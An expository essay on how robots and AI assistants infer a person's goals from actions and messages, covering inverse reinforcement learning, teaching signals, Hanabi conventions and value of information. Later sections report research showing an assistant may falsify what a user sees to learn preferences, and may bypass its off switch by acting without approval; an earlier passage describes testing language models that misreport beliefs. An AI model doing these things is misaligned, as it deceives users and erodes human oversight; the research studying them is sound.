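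Sometimes an observer can at least rule out a choice. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this, which is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. They study AI agents, but their result does not depend on how the agent works inside, so a robot trying to predict a person in an unfamiliar situation probably faces a similar limit.

Behaviour can also show that someone has misreported a belief, even when the observer does not know their goal. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops such a test for language models. If an agent acts only on what it believes, then an observer who knows the belief cannot predict the action any better by also knowing the truth. For example, someone who says every morning that the flour is equally likely to be in either cupboard, yet opens the correct one four times out of five, knows more than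 they admit, whatever they want the flour for. Passing the test proves much less, because a stated belief can be consistent with someone's actions without being the one they act on.

### Actions the robot misses or misreads

So far the robot has seen every action clearly. Seeing the person fetch milk rather than butter doubled the odds of pancakes, because a pancake maker fetches milk with probability 0.8 and a muffin maker with probability 0.4. Suppose the robot's camera now mistakes milk for butter, and butter for milk, a quarter of the time. The camera will report milk with probability 0.65 for a pancake maker and 0.45 for a muffin maker, so each report of milk multiplies the odds of pancakes by only 1.44. Two such reports on separate occasions roughly double the odds, as one clear view does. If the camera were wrong half the time, its reports would not change the odds at all.

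More data therefore compensates for random noise, as long as the errors are independent and the robot knows roughly how often they occur. Systematic errors remain however much data the robot collects, for example if its camera misreads the same carton in the same light every morning, or if it is always in the pantry when the person takes out the muffin cases.

A robot also loses information when it sees only the result of someone's actions. If it comes back to find a bowl of batter and a hot pan, it can't tell whether the person mixed the batter or heated the pan first. The order could have helped it infer whether the person was planning to make muffins when they started mixing. Without knowing the order, the robot has to average over every sequence of actions that could have produced the scene.

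Missing information can matter most when it concerns what the person saw. Kolb and colleagues built a household robot that has to guess the route of anyone it loses sight of. If the robot wrongly guesses that the person passed the kitchen while somebody was moving the flour, the probability it assigns to sugar rises from 0.50 to 0.95 without any real evidence.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

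AI researchers usually represent preferences as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. They call the task of inferring it from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why even flawless behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward function. If every action earns the same score, any behaviour is optimal, so that reward function fits whatever the person did. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the best choice unchanged. Two people who want quite different things may also have reason to act identically in that environment.

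A less obvious family of alternatives comes from a method called reward shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here r(s, a) is the true reward for action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and E denotes an expected value. The discount factor, γ, sets how much the next step counts compared with this one. The function h can assign any number to each situation. If it assigns 5 to having batter ready and 0 to everything else, and there is no discounting, the new reward r′ adds 5 points when the person finishes the batter and subtracts them when the batter is gone. Every complete plan keeps its old total, so a rational person behaves the same way under both rewards. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

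*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other kinds of data, such as comparisons between two courses of action. Several rewards can fit these data equally well too, even when the data are infinite. The harm from this ambiguity depends on what the machine will use the reward for.

The harm is easiest to see when the surroundings change. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward always fits a person's behaviour perfectly if it gives each action the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. On this account, a person opens the left cupboard because they find opening it rewarding. This predicts their behaviour perfectly until somebody moves the flour to the right cupboard while they watch. If they want flour, they will now go to the right cupboard, but the inferred reward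 still favours the left.

Such a change also resolves the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can identify the reward, up to a constant, by watching someone in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. If a person goes left when the flour is on the left, and right when they know it is on the right, they want flour. More recordings from the original kitchen would not have shown this. However, the proof assumes the observer knows how the person turns preferences into choices.

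### Odd preferences, or poor choices

Suppose the person burns the pancakes every Sunday. They may like them burnt, or they may be bad at judging the heat.

The Boltzmann model has a simple version of this problem. Its predictions depend only on the product of β and the values, so a careful person with mild preferences can act just like a careless person with strong ones. If β could be negative, reversing its sign and the sign of every value would also leave the predictions unchanged. Someone who loves muffins and usually chooses well would act exactly like someone who hates muffins and usually picks what they hate. Designers exclude the second person by assuming that β is positive, which their observations can't confirm.

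Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise the problem. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's rewards into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer has to find a planner and a reward that together produce the behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching cannot help.

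Any reward is consistent with the observed behaviour, because the observer can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly a machine could do as a result by its regret, the gap between the result it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under at least one reward it cannot rule out.

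When many theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that some absurd explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to act this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeed. A third is that they want to do anything else, and fail every time.

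Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also can't reliably rule out one that gets their goals backwards. A model in which the person minimises the negative of their reward predicts the same behaviour as one in which they maximise the reward itself, and its program is hardly longer.

The absurd explanations beat the sensible one only if the sensible one is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but leave this as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes after centuries of trying.

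These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if that explanation is more complicated than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Human behaviour is also complicated, and its shortest program might well work by representing goals and flawed ways of pursuing them. The absurd explanations would then have to build on that program, which would make them slightly longer than the sensible one.

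The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one could apply to physics. Someone could "explain" every event with a single law that lists them all, yet a preference for simple theories serves physicists well. One reply is that physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything the person will do. Dividing the behaviour into wants and mistakes adds no predictions about it, but the division matters to a helper, who aims to satisfy the wants and correct the mistakes. This reply seems fair, though the two cases are not entirely different, because physicists also use their laws to reason about events that never happen.

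Neither objection rules out the mirror image. The sensible version might be slightly simpler, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result only limits how much the two versions can differ in length, and doesn't show which is shorter.

A more practical objection is that people can say what they want. Someone who scrapes the pan and mutters "I've burnt them again" has given good evidence that they prefer their pancakes unburnt. But the remark is also behaviour, and someone who wanted burnt pancakes but always acted against their own goals could say the same thing. To count the remark as evidence, the robot has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hold that they can never be learned from observation alone. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree on who is being irrational. A message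 therefore does not resolve the ambiguity by itself, but the assumption it requires is modest and usually true.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine learn the rest from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores this by having a machine learn the planner as well as the reward. It assumes that people plan almost optimally and that they have the same bias across many tasks, and it describes the second assumption as very strong. The paper concludes that the approach might work, but needs better neural-network planners to be practical and still has to be tested on realistic tasks with human data.

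In the kitchen, that assumption would let the robot consider other things the person cooks besides pancakes. If the person also burns the milk, which hardly anyone likes burnt, they are probably misjudging the heat.

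## Can actions be made to reveal more without words?

A robot that shares the cooking can prompt the person to reach for the frying pan or the muffin tin sooner. The person can help by choosing actions that are easy to interpret. Partners who share a convention can also tell each other more with the same action than partners without one.

### Steering the person towards a revealing choice

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* uses the term "critical decision point" for a situation in which people with different goals would do different things next. A robot can find these points by comparing its predictions for each pair of goals:

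M(s, H) = Σ D(πᵢ(a | s, H), πⱼ(a | s, H))

Here s is the situation, H is the history of actions, and πᵢ(a | s, H) is the probability that a person with goal i takes action a next. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the sum covers every pair of goals. A situation counts as a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold the designer sets.

D could be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose that before the batter is made, the person picks up the whisk with probability 0.9 and the eggs with probability 0.1, whichever recipe they have in mind. M is then 0. Once the batter is ready, a pancake maker might reach for the pan with probability 0.9 and the tin with probability 0.1, and a muffin maker the reverse. M is now (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8, and the next action will probably reveal which recipe the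 person has in mind.

The robot steers the person to such a point through its choice of jobs. If it does the steps that many recipes share, such as fetching eggs and mixing batter, most of the steps left for the person reveal which recipe they are making. In an example from the paper, the person may be making a parfait or oatmeal. The robot fetches a spoon, which both recipes use. The person then gets either sugar, which means parfait, or salt, which means oatmeal.

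To choose its jobs, the robot builds a tree of possible futures in which its own moves alternate with the person's likely replies. It looks up to four moves ahead, follows only the five most likely actions at each point, and gives each future a cost:

cost = λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × information cost

The task cost is meant to favour actions that suit many recipes, since these probably help even if the robot has guessed wrong. The information cost favours futures in which the robot's belief about the recipe would change a lot. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 1 and 10. The robot takes the first step towards the future with the lowest cost, watches what the person does, and plans again.

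The paper tests this on 30 recipes, with a robot and a simulated person taking turns. A recipe takes 18.7 steps on average if neither partner wastes a step.

| How the robot chooses its actions | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steers towards critical decision points, using the history | 0.70 |
| Seeks the most information about the goal | 7.02 |
| Steers towards critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
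| Helps with the recipe it thinks most likely | 11.0 |

The last row shows Bayesian Delegation, a method that updates its belief after each action but does nothing to learn faster. When recipes overlap, it often acts on a wrong early guess. The steering robot usually stopped guessing wrongly about halfway through the recipe.

Steering can't explain the whole improvement, because the version that ignored the history did only slightly better than Bayesian Delegation. Bayesian Delegation also looked only two moves ahead. The simulated people suited the robot well, because they followed the recipe descriptions that had supplied its training data and never changed their minds.

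The paper reports only two meals with a physical robot, and one of the researchers played the human partner. The steering robot needed one extra step for the first meal and three for the second, while the other methods needed between seven and ten. Because the robot did not try to recognise actions by sight, the partner described each one aloud, so this test of inference without messages about the goal still depended on speech.

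The same approach helped a robot catch a hider in hide-and-seek, so it can work on someone who would rather keep their plan secret.

### Acting so as to teach

A cooperative person who knows the robot is unsure can choose actions partly for what they will reveal. The standard model for this is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the human in such a game should not simply act as they would alone, and that the best strategies can include active teaching.

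Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) give a cooking example in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The person wants soup, but the robot thinks they probably want salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, and only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot, which assumes people act as if it already knew their goal, fails to work out that they want soup. A robot that expects people to teach it their goal sees the same wait and reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

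*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also finds that waiting can be a signal in a cooking game. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but with a robot partner, picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot than waiting would.

This reasoning is circular. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on which action the person would choose. Fisac and colleagues deal with this using two linked equations:

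P(action | goal, belief) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, goal, belief))

new belief(goal) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × belief(goal)

"Belief" here is the robot's belief about the goal. The first equation is the Boltzmann model with a different measure of value, Q, which is what the whole team can expect to achieve after the action. Q therefore includes how much better the robot will help once it has updated its belief. The second equation is Bayes' rule. The two equations are circular, because Q depends on the new belief, which depends on the probability of the action, which depends on Q. A solution is a fixed point, a set of choices and interpretations that the equations leave unchanged. At a fixed point, the person acts as the robot expects, and the robot's interpretation is correct for someone who acts that way.

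In simulations with four recipes and β at 5, such a pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot paired with a person who ignored the robot's uncertainty. When the person was much more erratic, with β at 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, so teaching helps little if the teacher often acts at random. The simulated person followed the same equations as the robot's model of humans, which real people may not do.

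Finding a fixed point also takes too much computation for large problems, and a problem may have several fixed points. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who wants a robot to pick up either a blue or a red object, and who has a blue button and a red button to signal which. The buttons work if both partners expect the blue button to mean the blue object, or if both expect it to mean the red one. If their expectations differ, the robot picks up the wrong object every time.

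### Stopping after one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, avoid both problems in some games by limiting how far the person and robot reason about each other. They start with an imaginary person who acts as if alone. A literal robot expects this person, and a teaching person anticipates the literal robot's response. The reasoning ends with the robot they propose, which expects the teaching person.

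In one example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person wants shape A, and the person places a block at the side. This is the only good move for A but one of two equally good moves for B, so the odds of A double, from 1:4 to 1:2. The literal robot still thinks B is more likely and puts the last block on top, which completes B. Placing the block on top instead would have made the robot certain of B, so a person who wants A cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this is true whenever the robot's starting probability for A is below 1/3,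 however rational it assumes the person to be.

The teaching person considers how the literal robot will respond, and allows for it sometimes choosing badly. With the robot's own β at 1, their formulas give these expected team scores:

| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants A should therefore use the side, and someone who wants B should use the top, which leaves the robot in no doubt. A robot that expects a perfectly rational person to reason this way takes a block at the side as certain evidence that the person wants A.

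The signal also doesn't make the team do worse, because the top was already one of the best moves for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game "action-separable" if every goal has its own signal and no signal makes the team do worse. They prove that one round of reasoning, which is quick to compute, is optimal in such games. They leave to later work those games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

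The difference between 1.76 and 1.32 is small, and it exists only because the imagined robot sometimes chooses badly. By the same formulas, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in A to just 0.31 if the person's β is 1, and the robot still builds B. If β is 5, the belief rises to 0.71.

A person who isn't trying to teach causes a more serious problem. Someone who wants B and ignores the robot's uncertainty will place the block at the side half the time, and the robot will then confidently build A. If one person in five wants A, as the robot assumes, and nobody teaches, this robot builds the right shape for 60% of people, while the literal robot does so for 80%. If everyone teaches, this robot is right for 100% and the literal robot still for 80%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to the person's actions, and so gives them more control, even when its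 human model is wrong. That is a good argument for someone who uses the robot every day and can learn its signals, but a weak one for a first-time user.

### Interpreting actions literally

Conventions can fail in a similar way between strangers. A machine can learn to cooperate through self-play, which means playing with copies of itself. The copies often settle on signals that work well between them but mean nothing to anyone else.

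Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) illustrates this with a small card game. Alice sees a red or blue card, and the pair wins $5 if Bob guesses its colour. Alice can send Bob the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. After self-play, she might use 1 for red and 2 for blue, which wins $5 every time. But another pair could just as easily settle on the opposite code, so if Alice plays with a Bob from a randomly chosen pair, they will average $2.50. Showing the card would earn $4 with any partner.

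Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, developed a training method that makes Alice show the card. Each agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them. When it looks ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow the policy it is now learning, π₁. The value of an action is:

Q(a | history) = Σ P(situation | history, π₀) × [reward now + future value under π₁]

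Suppose π₀ chooses at random. A random Alice would send a 1 equally often with either colour, so Bob learns nothing from it. But if Alice shows him a red card, he knows it is red whatever her reason for showing it. Alice then discovers in training that numbers don't help Bob, so she pays the dollar to show the card.

This works only if the assumptions about the past and the future differ. Under older "cognitive hierarchy" methods, Alice would expect Bob to guess at random as well, so she would have no reason to pay for information he wouldn't use.

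Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, their method has only one solution. So in principle, agents trained separately will arrive at the same policy and play well together. In the card game Hanabi, agents that interpreted hints almost literally averaged 20.92 points out of 25.

Repeating the method adds inference in a controlled way. A level-2 agent uses the level-1 policy as its π₀, so it assumes that its partner acted sensibly. If the partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues found that agents at level 2 and above cooperated better than level-1 agents with a program trained to imitate human players. Meta AI also reports, without giving figures, that many Hanabi players found agents of this kind more intuitive to play with than earlier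 ones.

### Measuring what goes beyond the literal hint

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to detect information that Hanabi players get from more than the literal content of hints. Whenever a player plays a card, they calculate the probability that it would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. They average this over many plays, then subtract the proportion of plays that really failed:

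convention gap = average literal failure probability − observed failure rate

In their worked example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue, with a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. After removing the copies the player can see elsewhere, eight possible cards remain: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of these would fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. If players regularly succeed with such cards, they are probably using more than the literal hints.

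Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for two-player games between people, between people and AI agents, and between AI agents.

| Who is playing | Expected to fail | Failed | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners (people's plays only) | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

When people played with other people, the card that looked safest from the literal hints would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they chose. In these games, cards that no hint had pointed to failed only 22.3% of the time, compared with an expected 68.5%. When people played with AI partners, such cards failed 84.3% of the time, more than the expected 72.2%. People may have been looking for signals that the AI never sent, but the gap alone isn't enough to establish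 this.

The gap also depended heavily on the AI partner. Two of the three agents in the human-AI games chose their hints according to what they wanted the person to do, and people's gap was +24.1 points with one and +20.2 with the other. With the third agent, which mainly hinted at facts the person didn't yet have, the gap was +6.2 points. Partners were assigned at random, and the difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different agents.

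They prove that, over enough games, the gap will be zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. So if a gap persists and the first two conditions hold, the partner's choices must have conveyed more than their literal content.

A gap does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also creates one. In one simulation, such a partner produced a gap of +15.5 points when paired with a player programmed to play whatever card the hint pointed to. We also can't rule out chat or meaningful pauses from the records of human pairs, and either would break the second condition.

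The gap doesn't measure how well people play, either. One agent had a gap of +16.9 points on its own plays and failed 15.4% of the time. The other two had gaps of zero and almost never failed, because they played almost only safe cards. A player who does that will have a gap of zero no matter how informative their partner is.

For the same reason, the −0.6 for AI pairs is weak evidence about AI in general. Those pairs were simple rule-based programs, and 81.7% of their plays were certain to succeed. When Fukushima and colleagues tested agents trained with off-belief learning, the gap rose from +1.6 points at level 1 to +21.7 at level 5. The higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier, but they failed less often than the level-1 agent.

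The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap. Two people made 53% of the human plays with AI partners, though giving every participant equal weight only reduces the gap for those plays to +14.6.

### What people read into the machine's actions

People also try to work out what the machine intends and adjust their own plans. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person and an AI need both a fire extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. They can see each other but can't talk. If the AI assumes the person will go to the hydrant because it is nearer to them, the AI makes a long trip to the extinguisher. But if the AI heads for the hydrant itself, the person can see this and fetch the extinguisher, which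 is quicker overall.

To predict what people will infer, Yu and colleagues assume that people interpret the AI's actions with Bayes' rule, much as a robot interprets a person's. One version of their model assumes that people expect the AI to move roughly as a person would, so it takes the probability of each action from recordings of people playing the game. Yu and colleagues used the model to train one AI by rewarding it for actions that pointed clearly to its goal, and trained another to plan around people's inferences. In a grid game where both partners had to reach matching targets without talking, teams did significantly better with the second AI than with AIs that ignored those inferences. About 1,000 people took part across the experiments.

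Yang and Mavrogiannis used a similar idea in a robot that helps a person carry an object past an obstacle. The robot estimates how uncertain the person is about which side to pass, and penalises this uncertainty when choosing its actions. It measures the uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit if left and right seem equally likely and about 0.47 bits if one has a probability of 0.9. A small push to one side can therefore be worthwhile if it reduces the uncertainty, even if it does little to move the object forward. Each additional obstacle doubles the number of possible routes, so the partners have more to agree on.

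A robot's actions can also give people the wrong idea. A robot that steers towards critical decision points might fetch eggs only because many recipes use them, and the person might conclude that it has decided on pancakes. The simulated people in the cooking test never drew conclusions like this, so the test can't measure how much harm such mistakes would do.

### Changing what the person sees

An assistant could go further and change what the person sees to learn from their reaction. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goal would ever have a reason to do this. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the person more information.

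In one of their examples, a woman is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and a little about which company made its ordinary processor. The assistant knows neither preference but will later have to choose a computer for her. Neither computer is built for graphics processors, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant therefore makes one of them look as if it is built for graphics processors and watches which she picks.

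The pair could avoid this with a convention. She could pick the first computer if she generally prefers graphics computers and the second if she doesn't, regardless of which she would rather use now. But nobody would do that without agreeing on it beforehand. Emmons and colleagues instead assume that people act "naively", meaning that when a choice won't affect what happens later in the world, they pick whatever is best for them now. They prove that in some games, no pair of strategies is optimal unless the person stops acting naively or the assistant interferes.

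They avoid the word "deception", because someone who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. If the woman knew the strategy, she would know that the graphics label is sometimes false. Real users seldom know an assistant's strategy in that much detail, and many would probably feel deceived.

A communication channel removes this reason to interfere, but only if it lets the person send messages. Emmons and colleagues show that their result still holds when the assistant can tell the person anything, because only the person has the missing information. If messages can go both ways, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the person acts naively and the assistant doesn't interfere. The woman can say that she prefers graphics computers. A channel from the assistant to the person solves a different problem, in which the assistant hides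 incompatible software versions from a list because it can't say which ones will work.

When an assistant interferes because people make mistakes, messages may not help. Suppose one of two settings for a program is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting, so a person who reads the summary can expect that setting to be worth 4 on average. In the Boltzmann model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, as they are when the better setting is worth only 1. With β at 1, people average about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The assistant does slightly better by withholding the exact values, although neither partner has private information to share.

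The result about two-way communication also assumes that messages take no effort, are unlimited and are always understood. Emmons and colleagues expect real people and assistants to misunderstand each other sometimes. They add that an assistant with many decisions to make would become a burden if it asked about every one.

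## When is a message worth its cost?

A robot's question interrupts the person, takes time, and sometimes gets an unclear answer. The robot should ask only if it expects the answer to improve what it does next by enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

### Why free messages make planning easier

Messages can make it much easier to work out a good plan for a team, as well as passing on information. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) analyses teams whose members share one goal but may each see only part of the world. At every step, the members can send messages and then act. A plan specifies what each member will say and do after anything they might have seen or heard. The problem is to determine whether any plan can reach a given average score in a given number of steps.

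When the members can't send messages, this problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class NEXP. Even checking a proposed solution to a NEXP problem can take exponential time, which may at least double whenever the problem gets slightly bigger. With free messages, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve any PSPACE problem with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size, though it may need a very long time. Computer scientists generally believe the hardest NEXP problems are harder than anything in PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. Planning for a single agent that can't see everything is also PSPACE-complete, so free messages make planning for a team about as hard as planning for one such agent.

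To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose the person and the robot each make one of two possible observations at every step. After ten steps, the robot may have seen any of 1,024 sequences, and its plan needs an action for each. Even with two possible actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to plan the last step, a number with 309 digits. The planner can't choose the best action for each sequence separately, because the result also depends on what the person does, and the person is responding to things the robot hasn't seen.

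If both partners report everything they see, they always have the same information, so a single planner can choose for both of them. It can work through one sequence of observations at a time, reusing the same memory for each. Pynadath and Tambe prove that when messages are free, no plan beats one in which everyone honestly reports everything, because teammates can ignore any report they don't need.

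The benefit of free messages depends on what the team can see. In this table, P contains the problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check reasonably quickly. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown.

| What the team can see | No messages, or costly ones | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each member sees everything | P | P |
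| The members see everything between them | NEXP | P |
| The members miss something even between them | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody sees anything | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference when everyone already knows everything, or when nobody has anything to report. They help most when the team members have all the information between them but each has only part of it. In a kitchen, for example, the person may know the recipe while the robot knows that somebody moved the tin.

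These results assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that everyone knows they have arrived. They also describe the hardest cases, whereas a robot choosing between a pan and a tin can work out its plan easily, with or without messages.

### What to say when every message has a price

In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) study teams whose messages have a cost. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Neither can see the other, and a move sometimes fails, so a robot can't be sure where its partner is. They can exchange their positions at a cost.

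Goldman and Zilberstein find that adding messages with a cost does not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they consider. The worst case includes costs so high that the robots should never send a message, which leaves them with the same problem they had without messages. This is consistent with Pynadath and Tambe's model, in which planning gets easier only when messages are free.

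Choosing what to say is easier when every message costs the same. Suppose also that the robots know the whole situation once they have exchanged their latest observations. Then they never need to send anything but those observations, because a shorter message would cost just as much and might give the partner less information, while older observations would add nothing about the present. Each robot only has to choose between reporting its position and staying silent. If the robots move and observe independently, this choice depends on where both were when they last exchanged positions, where the robot making it is now, and the time.

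If some messages take fewer resources to send than others, a partial report may be more worthwhile than a full one. A robot might send one coordinate instead of both, or just its distance from a landmark that both robots know.

The result is harder to apply to a person, because Goldman and Zilberstein leave commitments and instructions to later work, and these are often the most useful things a person can say. The robot learns much more from "I'm going to make muffins" than from a report of what the person can see on the counter.

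### How messages affect who decides

A message can also change which partner makes the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has the same goal as the person it works for. The assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide whether it should act. In an earlier version of the game, the person knew everything the assistant knew, so the assistant lost nothing by waiting. In this version, each can know something the other doesn't.

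In one example, the person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these scores:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
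| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average score of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. An assistant that fully shares the person's goal therefore has a reason to bypass the off switch.

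A single message from either partner would raise the average score to 2, because the pair would run the code only when it matched the computer. If the assistant says which code it has, the person can make every decision and the assistant can always wait for approval. The person could instead say which version the computer runs, but the assistant could then make every decision without waiting, and the person would lose control.

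Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either partner can communicate everything they observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. When messages can carry only part of that information, more communication still never lowers the best score the pair can achieve, but it can make the assistant defer to the person less often, even when the assistant is the one that can say more. Someone who values the off switch as a safeguard therefore can't judge a new communication channel by the pair's score alone.

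The game lasts one round, and the person is perfectly rational and loses nothing by giving approval. If approval took the person's time, the assistant would have another reason to go ahead without it.

### What messages cost in practice

The message in the file example raises the average score by 0.25, so it is worth sending only if the penalty for sending it is less than 0.25. In practice, it is hard to put a number on that penalty.

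Much of a message's cost is the attention it takes. Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, warn that too many messages can overload a person, who may then work less well and trust the robot less. They call modelling these costs a crucial but under-explored problem. Software agents can also send each other too many messages. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM, an earlier system for coordinating such agents, tended to send unnecessary messages in a wide range of situations.

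Messages also cause delay. If the person needs five seconds to notice and answer the question, but would have reached for the frying pan in three, the robot would have found out sooner by watching. The delay matters less if the robot can do something useful while it waits, such as clearing the counter.

Even a prompt answer may be too vague to help. "Something with batter" fits pancakes and muffins equally well, so it doesn't help the robot decide between them. Unhelkar and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their robot only six fixed sentences and putting numbered labels around the workspace. A robot that accepts ordinary speech also has to infer what the person meant, and that inference is uncertain too.

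A clear answer can still be wrong. The person may not have decided what to make or may not know what they prefer. Or they may say "pancakes" to be polite, because the robot is already holding the frying pan. A wrong answer can do more harm than a vague one, because it gives the robot no obvious sign that it should keep watching.

### Calculating the value of an answer

The value of information is the expected gain in the outcome from learning something before acting:

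value of information = expected result with the answer − expected result without it

The robot should ask a question when this value is greater than the cost of asking. To calculate the value, the robot has to consider each answer it might get and what it would do after each one.

Suppose fetching the right tool is worth 10 and fetching the wrong one is worth −5. After seeing the person take out the milk, the robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to their making pancakes. If it fetches the frying pan now, its expected value is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (−5) = 5. If it asks first and the answer is always correct, it will fetch the right tool, which is worth 10. The answer is therefore worth 5, and the robot should ask if the question costs less than that.

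Now suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time, whichever recipe the person has in mind. If the robot follows it, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, so the answer is worth only 2, less than half as much as a perfect one, even though it raises the chance of a correct fetch from 67% to 80%.

An answer that is right two-thirds of the time has no value here. Hearing "muffins" would lower the robot's belief in pancakes to 1/2, which would give it no reason to change its decision about the pan. More generally, information has value only if it might change what the robot does, however much it teaches the robot about the person.

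Whether the robot should repeat a question depends on why the first answer might be wrong. Suppose the robot mishears one answer in five and has just heard "muffins". It is now 2/3 sure of muffins, so a second answer is worth another 2. If it had heard "pancakes", asking again would be pointless, because even a contradictory answer would leave pancakes more likely. If instead the person is sincerely mistaken, they will probably give the same answer again, and the robot will learn nothing from it.

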